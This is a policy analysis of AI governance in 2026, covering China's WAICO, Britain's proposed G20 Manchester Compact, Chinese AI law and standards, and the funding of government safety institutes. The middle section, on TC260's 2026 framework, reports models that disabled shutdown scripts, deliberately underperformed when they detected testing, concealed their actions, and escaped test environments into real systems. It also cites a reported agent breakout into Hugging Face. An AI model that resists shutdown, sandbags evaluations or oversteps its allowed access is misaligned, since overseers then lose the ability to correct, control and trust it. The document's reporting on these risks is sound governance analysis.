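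Ten days after the Geneva meeting, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports 29 founding members. Eight more countries had joined by the time SESEC published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing on Chinese standards for a European audience. In November, when China became the first country to formally approve the agreement, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the total at 38.

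SESEC lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Sixteen are from Asia, thirteen from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). No G7 country or EU member state has joined, and neither has India. China is the only member whose companies build leading models, so the organisation's members could not set effective limits on American developers.

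Its planned work is mostly about things other than safety. SESEC describes three priorities: building up developing countries' AI skills and access, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. The founding agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting safe and ethical AI. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will encourage real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

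WAICO is good evidence that China wants to lead an international organisation. A treaty approved by a national legislature is harder to abandon than Li's original speech. After New Delhi, IAPS had asked whether China would pursue its ambitions more assertively in Shanghai, and it did. But the treaty obliges China to support an organisation that no one has yet used to require tests of AI models. WAICO's decision-making body, the Council, can create working groups. The clearest signs that China was using WAICO to lead on safety would be a working group on dangerous capabilities, with its own staff and published methods, and the admission of a Western country with leading developers on terms that included joint testing. If the first programme of work covers only training, data centres and industrial partnerships, WAICO should count as development policy.

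### Britain's Manchester Compact

The strongest sign that the West was returning to the concerns of Bletchley came from London. By September 2026, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, had begun to present Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could improve themselves without human direction.

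Burnham relied on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the institute's finding that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The institute was highly uncertain, but believed that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Its warning directly concerns loss of control, unlike Trump's June order.

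Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact", and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
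- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 is a better test than WAICO or the old summits' guest lists, because it brings together the governments with the most influence over leading developers. It is also a harder test. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, and Trump had publicly opposed strong regulation less than two weeks before Burnham spoke.

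Some of the guardrails would demand much more than others. Nearly any government can agree, as China's already has, that humans should control AI. Independent checks would be much harder to agree to, because American companies would have to show outsiders how they manage their most valuable models, and Chinese authorities would have to accept scrutiny of companies they supervise closely. A compact that contained only the general principle would therefore be weak evidence. One that specified which incidents developers must report, to whom and how soon, or that let outside experts test a model before its release, would be a substantial change from New Delhi. If the United States accepted such terms, the case that its retreat was temporary would be much stronger. If China accepted them and the United States refused, that would be the best evidence yet for a lasting reversal.

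The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If the standards include tests for loss of control, that would show the proposal has technical content. The American and Chinese delegations' responses would show whether either is willing to discuss it.

Burnham has put international agreement ahead of a British AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want common safeguards first, although a parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated bill. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, includes fines for breaches, but it covers the defences of essential services, not the testing of AI models.

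There is a reasonable argument for seeking G20 agreement before legislating, since a British law written alone might differ from whatever the G20 agrees. This order also lets ministers postpone difficult legislation. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, so introducing a bill with compulsory testing before then would show that the government meant it. If the G20 fails to agree and ministers still introduce no bill, the Manchester Compact will have led to little action.

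### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next meeting in the series that began at Bletchley, in Geneva in 2027. The simplest test is to compare its final text with New Delhi's. Another page on trustworthy AI would show no change, while resuming the Seoul ministers' unfinished work on thresholds for severe risk would be a clear break with the last two summits. Governments could also ask companies to account for the promises they made in Seoul. If Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI published safety frameworks, that would be better evidence of Chinese concern than another endorsement from Beijing.

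China's participation in the Swiss summit should be easier to interpret than it was in India. Switzerland is not a strategic rival of China, China no longer needs to save WAICO for a launch in Shanghai, and the hosts can choose dates that avoid the Chinese New Year. If China again sends a small delegation that says little about frontier AI, none of the explanations offered for New Delhi will apply.

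## Whether China turns guidance into binding rules and compulsory testing

A lasting reversal should lead China to require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. Such a requirement would be much stronger evidence than what Chinese delegates say at summits. By early December 2026, Chinese authorities had published a good deal about loss of control, but hardly any of it was binding.

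### Which Chinese documents have legal force

Chinese authorities publish documents about AI that range from binding statutes to advice, though English-language reports often call them all "rules". Under the Administrative Penalty Law, officials can punish a company only on the basis of a law, a regulation or a formal rule from a ministry or local government, so an agency cannot attach a fine to guidelines or a framework. Under the Standardization Law, a national standard is either mandatory, with a number beginning "GB", or recommended, with a number beginning "GB/T". Nobody may sell a product or offer a service that fails a mandatory standard, but companies may ignore a recommended one.

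| Document | Who issues it | What a breach can cost | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any penalty, including detention | The Cybersecurity Law, with an AI article since January 2026 |
| Regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Fines, closure, loss of permits | Data security regulations with an article on AI training data |
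| Departmental measure | A ministry or regulator, such as the CAC | Warnings and fines, normally up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) unless a higher law allows more | Algorithm filing, deepfakes, registration of public chatbots, companion chatbots |
| Mandatory standard | The State Council or the national standards authority | The product or service cannot go on the market | The technical standard for labelling AI-generated content |
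| Recommended standard | The national standards authority | Nothing, unless officials rely on it when they apply a measure | Safety requirements for generative AI services |
| Policy guidelines | One or more ministries | Nothing | The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents |
| Framework, technical document or benchmark | A standards committee or research centre | Nothing | The three AI safety frameworks, the industry ministry's benchmark |

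Most of the Chinese rules that foreign writers call AI regulations are departmental measures. Their fines are trivial for a company the size of Alibaba. The CAC has more leverage through registration, because a company cannot release a chatbot to the public until officials have registered it.

A recommended standard can become compulsory in practice. The standard behind the CAC's test questions is only recommended, but CAC officials use it to judge applications, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot follows it. A count of Chinese standards needs to identify the ones that work this way. An industry ministry official put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200 in August, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), but that total doesn't show how many of them companies have to follow in practice.

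Provinces and large cities can pass regulations that bind companies in their own territory. Shenzhen and Shanghai did so for AI in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Liaowang, describes local AI laws as useful experiments that prepare the way for more forward-looking safety legislation.

### What a developer already has to do

A commentary published by Caixin Global names four main tools in the present system: algorithm filing, compulsory safety assessment, content labelling and ethics review. Algorithm filing is the oldest and began in March 2022. Within ten working days of launch, a company whose algorithm can influence public opinion tells the CAC what the service does and what type of algorithm it uses, and attaches its own risk assessment. Officials designed the filing system with news feeds and shopping apps in mind.

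A chatbot for the general public faces a stricter check, which takes place before launch. The developer applies to the CAC's provincial office with a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials test the model themselves and send the application to Beijing for a decision.

The tests come from a technical document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024 and that later became the recommended standard. Assessors examine at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. They apply the 90% pass mark to at least 1,000 questions from the bank. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a company could pass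 by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

The questions cover 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medical advice. No group deals with biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. A question about making a weapon could appear under the first group, which includes terrorism and violence, but the answer would show only whether the model refuses.

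China's registration test differs from a dangerous-capability test. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers usually bypass its refusals, then measure how much useful help it gives. A model that knows a great deal about pathogens but refuses to discuss them would do well on the registration test and badly on a dangerous-capability test. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing.

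In the 2024 document, TC260 advised developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass mark for these frontier dangers, so a developer could register a model that nobody had checked for them.

The registration rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover models that a company is still developing or uses internally, where some of the worst loss-of-control problems could begin. However, under ethics review procedures in force since December 2023, outside experts must review certain projects before they go ahead, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. But these procedures do not require any test of the finished model.

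The other two binding instruments have less to do with frontier AI. Since September 2025, companies have had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden marker in the file's data. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for security failures with the most serious consequences to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The fine could apply to an AI company whose poor security led to a disaster, but the law's article on AI doesn't require anyone to test models.

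Caixin Global's commentary judges this system effective against malicious use and technical failures, but weaker on wider effects such as unemployment. That is probably fair for fraud, deepfakes and unreliable chatbots, but it is too generous for the most serious misuse. A regulator that doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon can hardly know whether its rules are preventing such help.

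### Three frameworks on loss of control

TC260 deals with loss of control more directly in its AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which it has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, compares the first two. In 2024 the committee wrote that nobody could rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted the passage when the document came out, even though the organisation doubts that Chinese and Western officials mean the same thing by safety.

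The 2025 edition made the scenario more specific by describing a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in an AI system's intelligence, after which the system seeks resources and power. It also added "preventing loss of control" to the framework's principles. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. SESEC says this was also the first edition with principles for grading risks.

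The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the 2025 text perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern AI system inevitably gives it knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warned that extremists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI systems that look up documents as they answer. Among other remedies, it proposed keeping sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. This is a real safety measure that some Western developers also use, but developers in China are not required to adopt it.

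The committee published the third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). Its preface no longer limits loss of control to future systems. The committee writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Prime Minister Burnham described much the same danger in London eleven weeks later.

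A box in the new edition cites industry reports of what TC260 calls unintended autonomous behaviour. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment to get a better score and intruded into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, as well as the validity of safety tests. The main text classes it as an inherent risk of models, alongside false answers and weak safeguards.

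The committee does not name the models. The last example closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Straits Times also mentions this incident. Some official Chinese concern is about American systems. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for quickly creating a comprehensive system to control AI risks. A government that sees the danger mainly in foreign models has good reason to strengthen its defences but less reason to test its own companies' products.

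TC260 lists three main criteria for grading risks: where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. It calls for officials to match their response to the grade. The intelligence criterion could one day become the trigger for a binding rule on frontier models. But the other two might lower the grade of a very capable model that only a laboratory's own staff use, since it would have few users and no public application.

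In the framework's general principles, TC260 also calls for active study of consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. It calls promoting innovation and development the first priority, but the same sentence gives development and safety equal weight and calls the prevention of risk the starting point and goal of governance. The 2024 edition used the same formula, so its return in 2026 isn't evidence of a change in either direction. The call to study norms is better evidence of change, although it doesn't commit anyone to adopting them.

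The catalogue of risks is also broader than an English reader would expect from the word "safety". Under supply-chain risks, TC260 lists export controls by "certain countries" that cut off chips and software. This range reflects the breadth of the Chinese term *anquan* and is a reason to judge the framework by particular passages rather than by its length.

The framework does not bind developers. TC260, a standards committee, did not issue it as a standard of either kind. A company that ignored the box on unintended behaviour would break no rule and would not have to explain why. The document can still influence companies, because they know that the CAC guided the drafting and may expect its officials to ask about the same subjects.

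### Agents, a benchmark and a promise of standards

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, these call for developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system flaws. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over decisions an agent makes on its own.

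The guidelines are two steps away from a departmental measure with penalties, or one if officials skip the standards stage. They are still the most likely source of a binding Chinese rule that touches on loss of control. Several authorities are already working on agents, and TC260 added an appendix on managing their risks to the 2026 framework. The public can also easily see and resent failures by agents, such as an emptied bank account. A rule written for such cases would probably require a way to interrupt an agent, which would also help with more serious failures, but it might not require tests for deception or self-copying.

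The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has its own testing project. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts on 13 July 2026 to help build a safety benchmark, and gave them until the next day to apply. The centre said that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform to help it comply.

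The ministry's benchmark will cover six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated programs will feed a model many unusual inputs while people supervise. The aims include fewer false answers and data leaks, and better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Work on jailbreaks would make it harder to extract help with weapons, but none of the six dimensions is specifically about biological weapons, hacking ability or loss of control. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, as the CAC's registration tests do, so the ministry may just be automating the same list. It may still add tests, and being able to run a standard benchmark on every large model would make it much easier to add a dangerous-capability test later.

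The strongest official promise so far came from the state planning agency on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference that China would speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, together with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole AI life cycle.

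The phrase "whole life cycle" matters most for frontier AI because standards that begin with development could cover training and internal use. The present registration system does not cover these, as it applies when a service is about to open to the public. According to press reports summarised in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are expected to come under the new standards, but the reports give no timetable. It is also not known whether the standards will be mandatory.

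Wang gave a reason that would have fit in at the Bletchley summit. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that he pointed to several AI safety incidents around the world in 2026 and said no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone. He wanted countries to study safety standards together and to cooperate in reporting software flaws and warning of risks. Such a speech is easy to give, but this one came from an agency that focuses mainly on economic growth, where officials are less used to talking about AI's dangers than officials at the CAC are.

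### The general AI law

Chinese officials have been promising an AI law for years. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both included a draft AI law to be submitted to the national legislature, but the 2025 plan dropped it. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law Recent Developments* describes a June 2025 front-page article in China's Legal Daily about legislators who were still proposing an AI law.

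In 2026 the subject came back, with wording that became somewhat firmer over the year:

| Date | Who | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| March | Zhao Leji, head of the legislature's Standing Committee | To step up research on AI legislation |
| March | He Rong, justice minister | To speed up research on AI legislation |
| May | The State Council, in its agenda for the year | To accelerate comprehensive AI legislation |
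| 31 July | Jiang Yi, spokesman for the planning agency | To speed up the legislative process for the AI law |
| August | Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI | To speed up research on broader AI legislation |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, planning agency | To speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law |

Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that He Rong wanted to encourage innovation as well as guard against risks. In TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, the planning agency's July promise to speed up the AI law comes at the end of a list that begins with faster innovation and wider use of AI. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the cabinet planned related work on data, algorithms and supply chains at the same time. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI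 law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that in April a research official at the legislature signalled some new priorities but kept much of the earlier policy thinking.

Zhao's speech shows why it can matter whether the legislature plans to formulate a law or only to research one. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reports that he named four laws the legislature planned to formulate in 2026, on finance, financial stability, public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, and transnational corruption. He mentioned AI only as a subject for research. On 6 November the Standing Committee passed two of the four, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It approved the WAICO agreement at the same meeting, so China finished joining its own international AI organisation before it had a national AI law.

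Scholars have meanwhile written drafts, including one from Zhejiang University in October. An official draft would be much better evidence than another promise, because the plans for 2023 and 2024 were more specific than anything officials said in 2026, and nothing came of them. Even a finished law might do little for frontier safety. A "basic" law in China often sets out principles and responsibilities and leaves the details to ministries, so an AI law could be just a longer version of the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law.

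### Does guidance lead to rules or replace them?

On a hopeful reading of this activity, Chinese authorities work out their ideas in frameworks and guidelines and then make them binding. SESEC took this view of the first framework. It expected new Chinese standards largely to follow the framework's basic elements, and thought those drafting AI legislation would likely refer to it. On a sceptical reading, officials publish frameworks to show concern at home and abroad without slowing Chinese companies down.

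Content labelling is a good case to check, because TC260 also wrote the early guidance on it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Binding rules on deepfakes take effect and require labels |
| August 2023 | TC260 publishes a practice guide on how to label AI-generated content |
| September 2024 | The CAC publishes draft labelling measures and a draft mandatory standard |
| March 2025 | Regulators issue the final versions |
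| September 2025 | Both take effect |
| 2026 | Enforcement intensifies |

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) covers the last step, naming labelling as one of the main causes of stricter enforcement that year. It took two years to get from TC260's labelling guide to a mandatory standard in force. If loss of control had followed the same timetable, the first framework would have led to a binding standard by September 2026, but TC260 published a third framework that month instead.

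Two years is the pace of only one case, and loss of control is a harder subject than labels. But the order of events is a bigger reason to doubt the hopeful reading. Regulators made labels compulsory seven months before TC260 explained how to apply them. The binding measures on chatbots likewise took effect in August 2023, six months before TC260 released its document on how to test models. In both cases a short legal duty came first and technical guidance filled in the details, whereas dangerous abilities are covered by plenty of guidance but no such duty.

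Slow procedure can't explain the gap either. In 2023 the CAC's generative AI measures went from first draft to taking effect in about four months, even though companies lobbied against the draft. If Chinese leaders urgently wanted a rule on dangerous abilities, the CAC could probably have one in place within a year.

The frameworks also have a diplomatic use, so a government that wanted to lead on AI diplomacy would have reason to publish them even if it never meant to bind its own companies. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), TC260 wrote the first one to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, companies and others. In its statement on the second, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC looked forward to cooperation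 under multilateral mechanisms. All three have English and Chinese versions, and in the third TC260 recommends WAICO as a platform for international work.

Still, binding rules on agents seem likely in 2027 or 2028, because Chinese regulators have repeatedly made guidance binding where the public could see the harm and officials could check compliance easily. Compulsory tests for biological weapons or loss of control are possible by the end of 2027 but, on the present evidence, less likely than not. Officials can easily check whether a label is present, but testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires specialists, secure facilities and deep access to the model. A compulsory test would therefore depend partly on how CnAISDA and similar bodies develop. If Singer and Sheehan are right that confident leaders tighten control, both binding rules and compulsory tests are somewhat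 more likely.

### What would count as a binding frontier rule

Observers can easily disagree about whether a new Chinese rule is the one that matters, so it helps to set the requirements in advance, and five are enough. In the table, half a point means that the authorities have the necessary power but use it for something else.

| Requirement | What would satisfy it | What China had in early December 2026 | Score |
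|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Duties apply because of what a model can do, or the computing power used to train it | Duties apply when a service is open to the public and can influence opinion; the 2026 framework grades systems partly by intelligence, but without legal effect | 0 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Developers must test for help with weapons, hacking or loss of control | Compulsory tests of content, data and refusals | 0 |
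| Power to stop a release | An authority can block or withdraw a model that fails | The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, on other grounds | ½ |
| Penalties | Breaking the rule costs the developer something | Warnings, fines and suspension, for other breaches | ½ |
| One enforced case | An authority has stopped or punished a developer under the rule | None publicly known that concerns dangerous abilities | 0 |

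China scores one out of five. The two half points matter because they are in the areas that other governments find hardest. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already decides whether each public chatbot may launch, and companies accept this. Its registration system covers almost every chatbot in the country, and no Western government has a comparable system to build on. To turn registration into a rule for frontier models, the CAC would only need to add dangerous-capability tests to the filing and extend the requirement to powerful models that aren't offered to the public.

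On the same requirements, how China compares with the West depends on which Western government is considered. The EU's AI Act meets the first four on paper. It sets a threshold of computing power, requires developers of the riskiest models to test them against deliberate attacks, and lets the European Commission restrict a model or fine its developer. The Commission gained these powers so recently that it has had little time to bring a case. The US federal government forced a model offline in June 2026, but it had no standing rule for when it would do so. No Chinese regulator is known to have forced a model offline over dangerous abilities.

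People close to Chinese policy have already described the missing parts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down a system. Its many contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax.

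The report states that it commits none of them. It also treats misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing dangers today, and calls for forward-looking assessment of catastrophic ones. Qiao and colleagues examined how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier risks and found most of them fairly strong on institutions but weaker on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. China's low score on binding frontier rules is therefore not unusual, but a country ahead of the West on AI safety would be expected to score above the average.

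### Dates to watch in 2027

| Indicator | When to look | How much it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature's work report promises to formulate an AI law rather than research one | The annual session in March | Something, since two of the four laws that Zhao named in 2026 passed within eight months |
| The State Council's plan lists a draft AI law for the legislature | Around May | A little; the plans for 2023 and 2024 did the same without result |
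| The CAC turns the agent guidelines into measures with penalties | Any time; the guidelines will be a year old in May | A good deal if developers must test for loss of control, otherwise not much |
| The first life-cycle safety standards appear | Any time | Much more if they are mandatory ("GB") or the CAC uses them for registration |
| TC260 publishes a fourth framework | Cybersecurity week in September | Almost nothing, because it would probably do so under any of the three views |
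| The authorities publish an official draft of the AI law | Before the Standing Committee's last session of the year, usually in December | A good deal, depending on whether it has a capability trigger |
| A regulator delays or withdraws a model because of a dangerous-capability test | At each major Chinese release | The strongest evidence available, even without a new law |

The Standing Committee meets roughly every two months and usually reads a bill three times before it votes. A draft that first appears late in 2027 would therefore probably not become law until 2028, when the present legislature's term ends in March and its successor draws up its own five-year legislative plan. This makes the March 2027 work report an important indicator. If it still lists AI as a subject for legislative research, a general law before the change of legislature becomes unlikely, and any binding rule on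 frontier models would have to come from the CAC or from a mandatory standard.

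## Money and powers of the government safety institutes

A government has to pay specialists to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Compulsory testing in China would need a body with staff and secure laboratories. A Western return to safety should show up in the budgets of the institutes that already test models. Budgets are also easier to compare than speeches because they come out every year in much the same form.

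### How budgets can mislead

Announced sums can sound larger than they are. In June 2025 the British government said that the AI Security Institute would get £240 million, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as part of a boost for the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That October, DSIT (2025) published a yearly plan of £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Those four years add up to £240 million, so the June announcement almost certainly described a small cut in annual funding. According to a footnote in the plan, the money would maintain current operations.

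Agencies also don't always spend all the money they receive. For fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, Congress gave CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $51.0 million for AI, but the agency committed only $38.2 million of it, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. For 2026, NIST expected to commit $70.0 million. Commitments alone would therefore show growth of 83%, but Congress raised the AI budget by only 10%, to $56.0 million. Most of the other $14.0 million was probably left over from 2025.

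An institute can also keep its budget but test different things or stop publishing its findings, so its output needs checking as well as its budget.

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office safety unit (EU) | CnAISDA (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Latest budget** | $11 million base; $27 million requested for 2027 | £60 million planned for 2026/27, plus £120 million with no published split by year | Part of the European Commission's budget | No budget of its own visible in June 2025 |
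| **Staff** | Not listed separately; 34 extra posts requested | Over 100 technical staff | Part of the Commission's staff | No staff of its own visible in June 2025 |
| **Legal basis** | Set up by the Commerce Department; no statute yet | Directorate of a ministry | The AI Act | A network with government support, on unclear terms |
| **Access to models before release** | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Developers must notify the Commission of the most powerful models, but need no approval | No sign of any in June 2025 |
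| **Published results** | Evaluations, until it stopped publishing in 2026 | Test results and a trends report | Guidance and a code of practice | No tests of its own |

Only the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has legal powers over developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine its developer. The American and British institutes depend on the companies' consent, which also affects what the public learns. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a parliamentary exchange he published, the Labour MP Byrne (2026) complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. That would give British testers much better access, but companies could still withdraw it unless Parliament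 required them to provide it.

### CAISI's budget, year by year

The Trump administration has tried to shrink NIST while protecting its AI work. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, and Congress gave NIST more than twice that amount.

| US fiscal year | NIST as a whole | NIST's AI work | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1,157.0 million received | $51.0 million received, $38.2 million committed | Not listed separately |
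| 2026 | $831.9 million requested, $1,847.1 million received | $56.0 million received | Up to $10 million from Congress; NIST later put the base at $11 million |
| 2027 | $853.9 million requested; House version $1,299.8 million | $73.0 million requested | $27 million requested |

For 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the centre that tests frontier models, according to wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. This guarantees a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole but not for CAISI.

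In the 2027 budget request, CAISI's extra $16 million is the only programme increase at NIST. The agency's total budget would fall by 54%, or by 28% excluding the special projects that Congress had added, and funding for its biotechnology work would fall by 35%. This exception suggests that the administration does not see testing AI models as a waste of money.

Most of the increase was probably settled before the alarm over Mythos in April 2026, which suggests that the alarm did not cause it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, describes how the agency's request goes to the Commerce Department and then to the White House budget office, months before the president sends it to Congress. This supports the view that the reversal never happened, because federal testing was due to grow while the administration was still avoiding the word "safety".

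Congress has not yet approved the request, however. The House version would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, almost exactly what the administration wanted, but that total does not show how much would go to CAISI. The amount requested for CAISI is also slightly uncertain, since Gates and Szakal give a different figure of $28 million.

### Safety, standards or competition?

NIST says the increase is meant to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The spending plan, however, is mostly about testing. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

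The list of new jobs gives a better idea of the work than either description. Of the 34 posts, five are for scientists who evaluate AI, two are for senior specialists in offensive hacking, and only one is for a standards architect. NIST names cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats as subjects for testing, all of which were concerns at Bletchley, but it does not mention loss of control. On this evidence, CAISI does real safety work on misuse, which officials justify as a way to beat foreign competitors.

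In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that compared them with American ones on performance and cost as well as security. Finding a flaw in a Chinese model is useful to foreign buyers, but it also helps American companies sell their own models, so Washington gives up nothing by publishing it. A critical report on an American model, published around the time of its release, would be much better evidence that CAISI puts safety first.

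CAISI's place in pre-release testing is also less secure than the budget request suggests. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to new models before and after release. CAISI's researchers examined Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. But as early access became important to the White House, Trump issued an order that month that let the NSA's director decide which models to cover and made CAISI an adviser.

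By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), a version of the same Associated Press story, adds that the "tiny" division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

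Closer ties to the White House could mean that senior officials now take the tests seriously, or that they want to control what CAISI releases. Outsiders can't tell which while the results stay secret, but they can count the evaluation reports on frontier models that CAISI publishes, which is how NIST measures CAISI's performance. The target for fiscal 2027 is eight reports if Congress grants the budget increase and four if it doesn't. If CAISI has published none by 30 September 2027, it will have missed even the lower target.

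A statute could make CAISI harder to redirect. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, also sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, and this bill will also need to be reintroduced in January. For durability, the important details of any new version are whether it requires tests of American models and whether CAISI must publish the results.

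### Britain's institute after the October budget

The AI Security Institute is the best funded of the three national bodies. Its planned £60 million is worth about $82 million at the exchange rate Carnegie Endowment researchers used in 2025. That is roughly seven times CAISI's base, although Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's.

The AI Security Institute has also produced the most with its funding. DSIT's annual report for 2025/26 says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. In one study, it found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. The institute has also given more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

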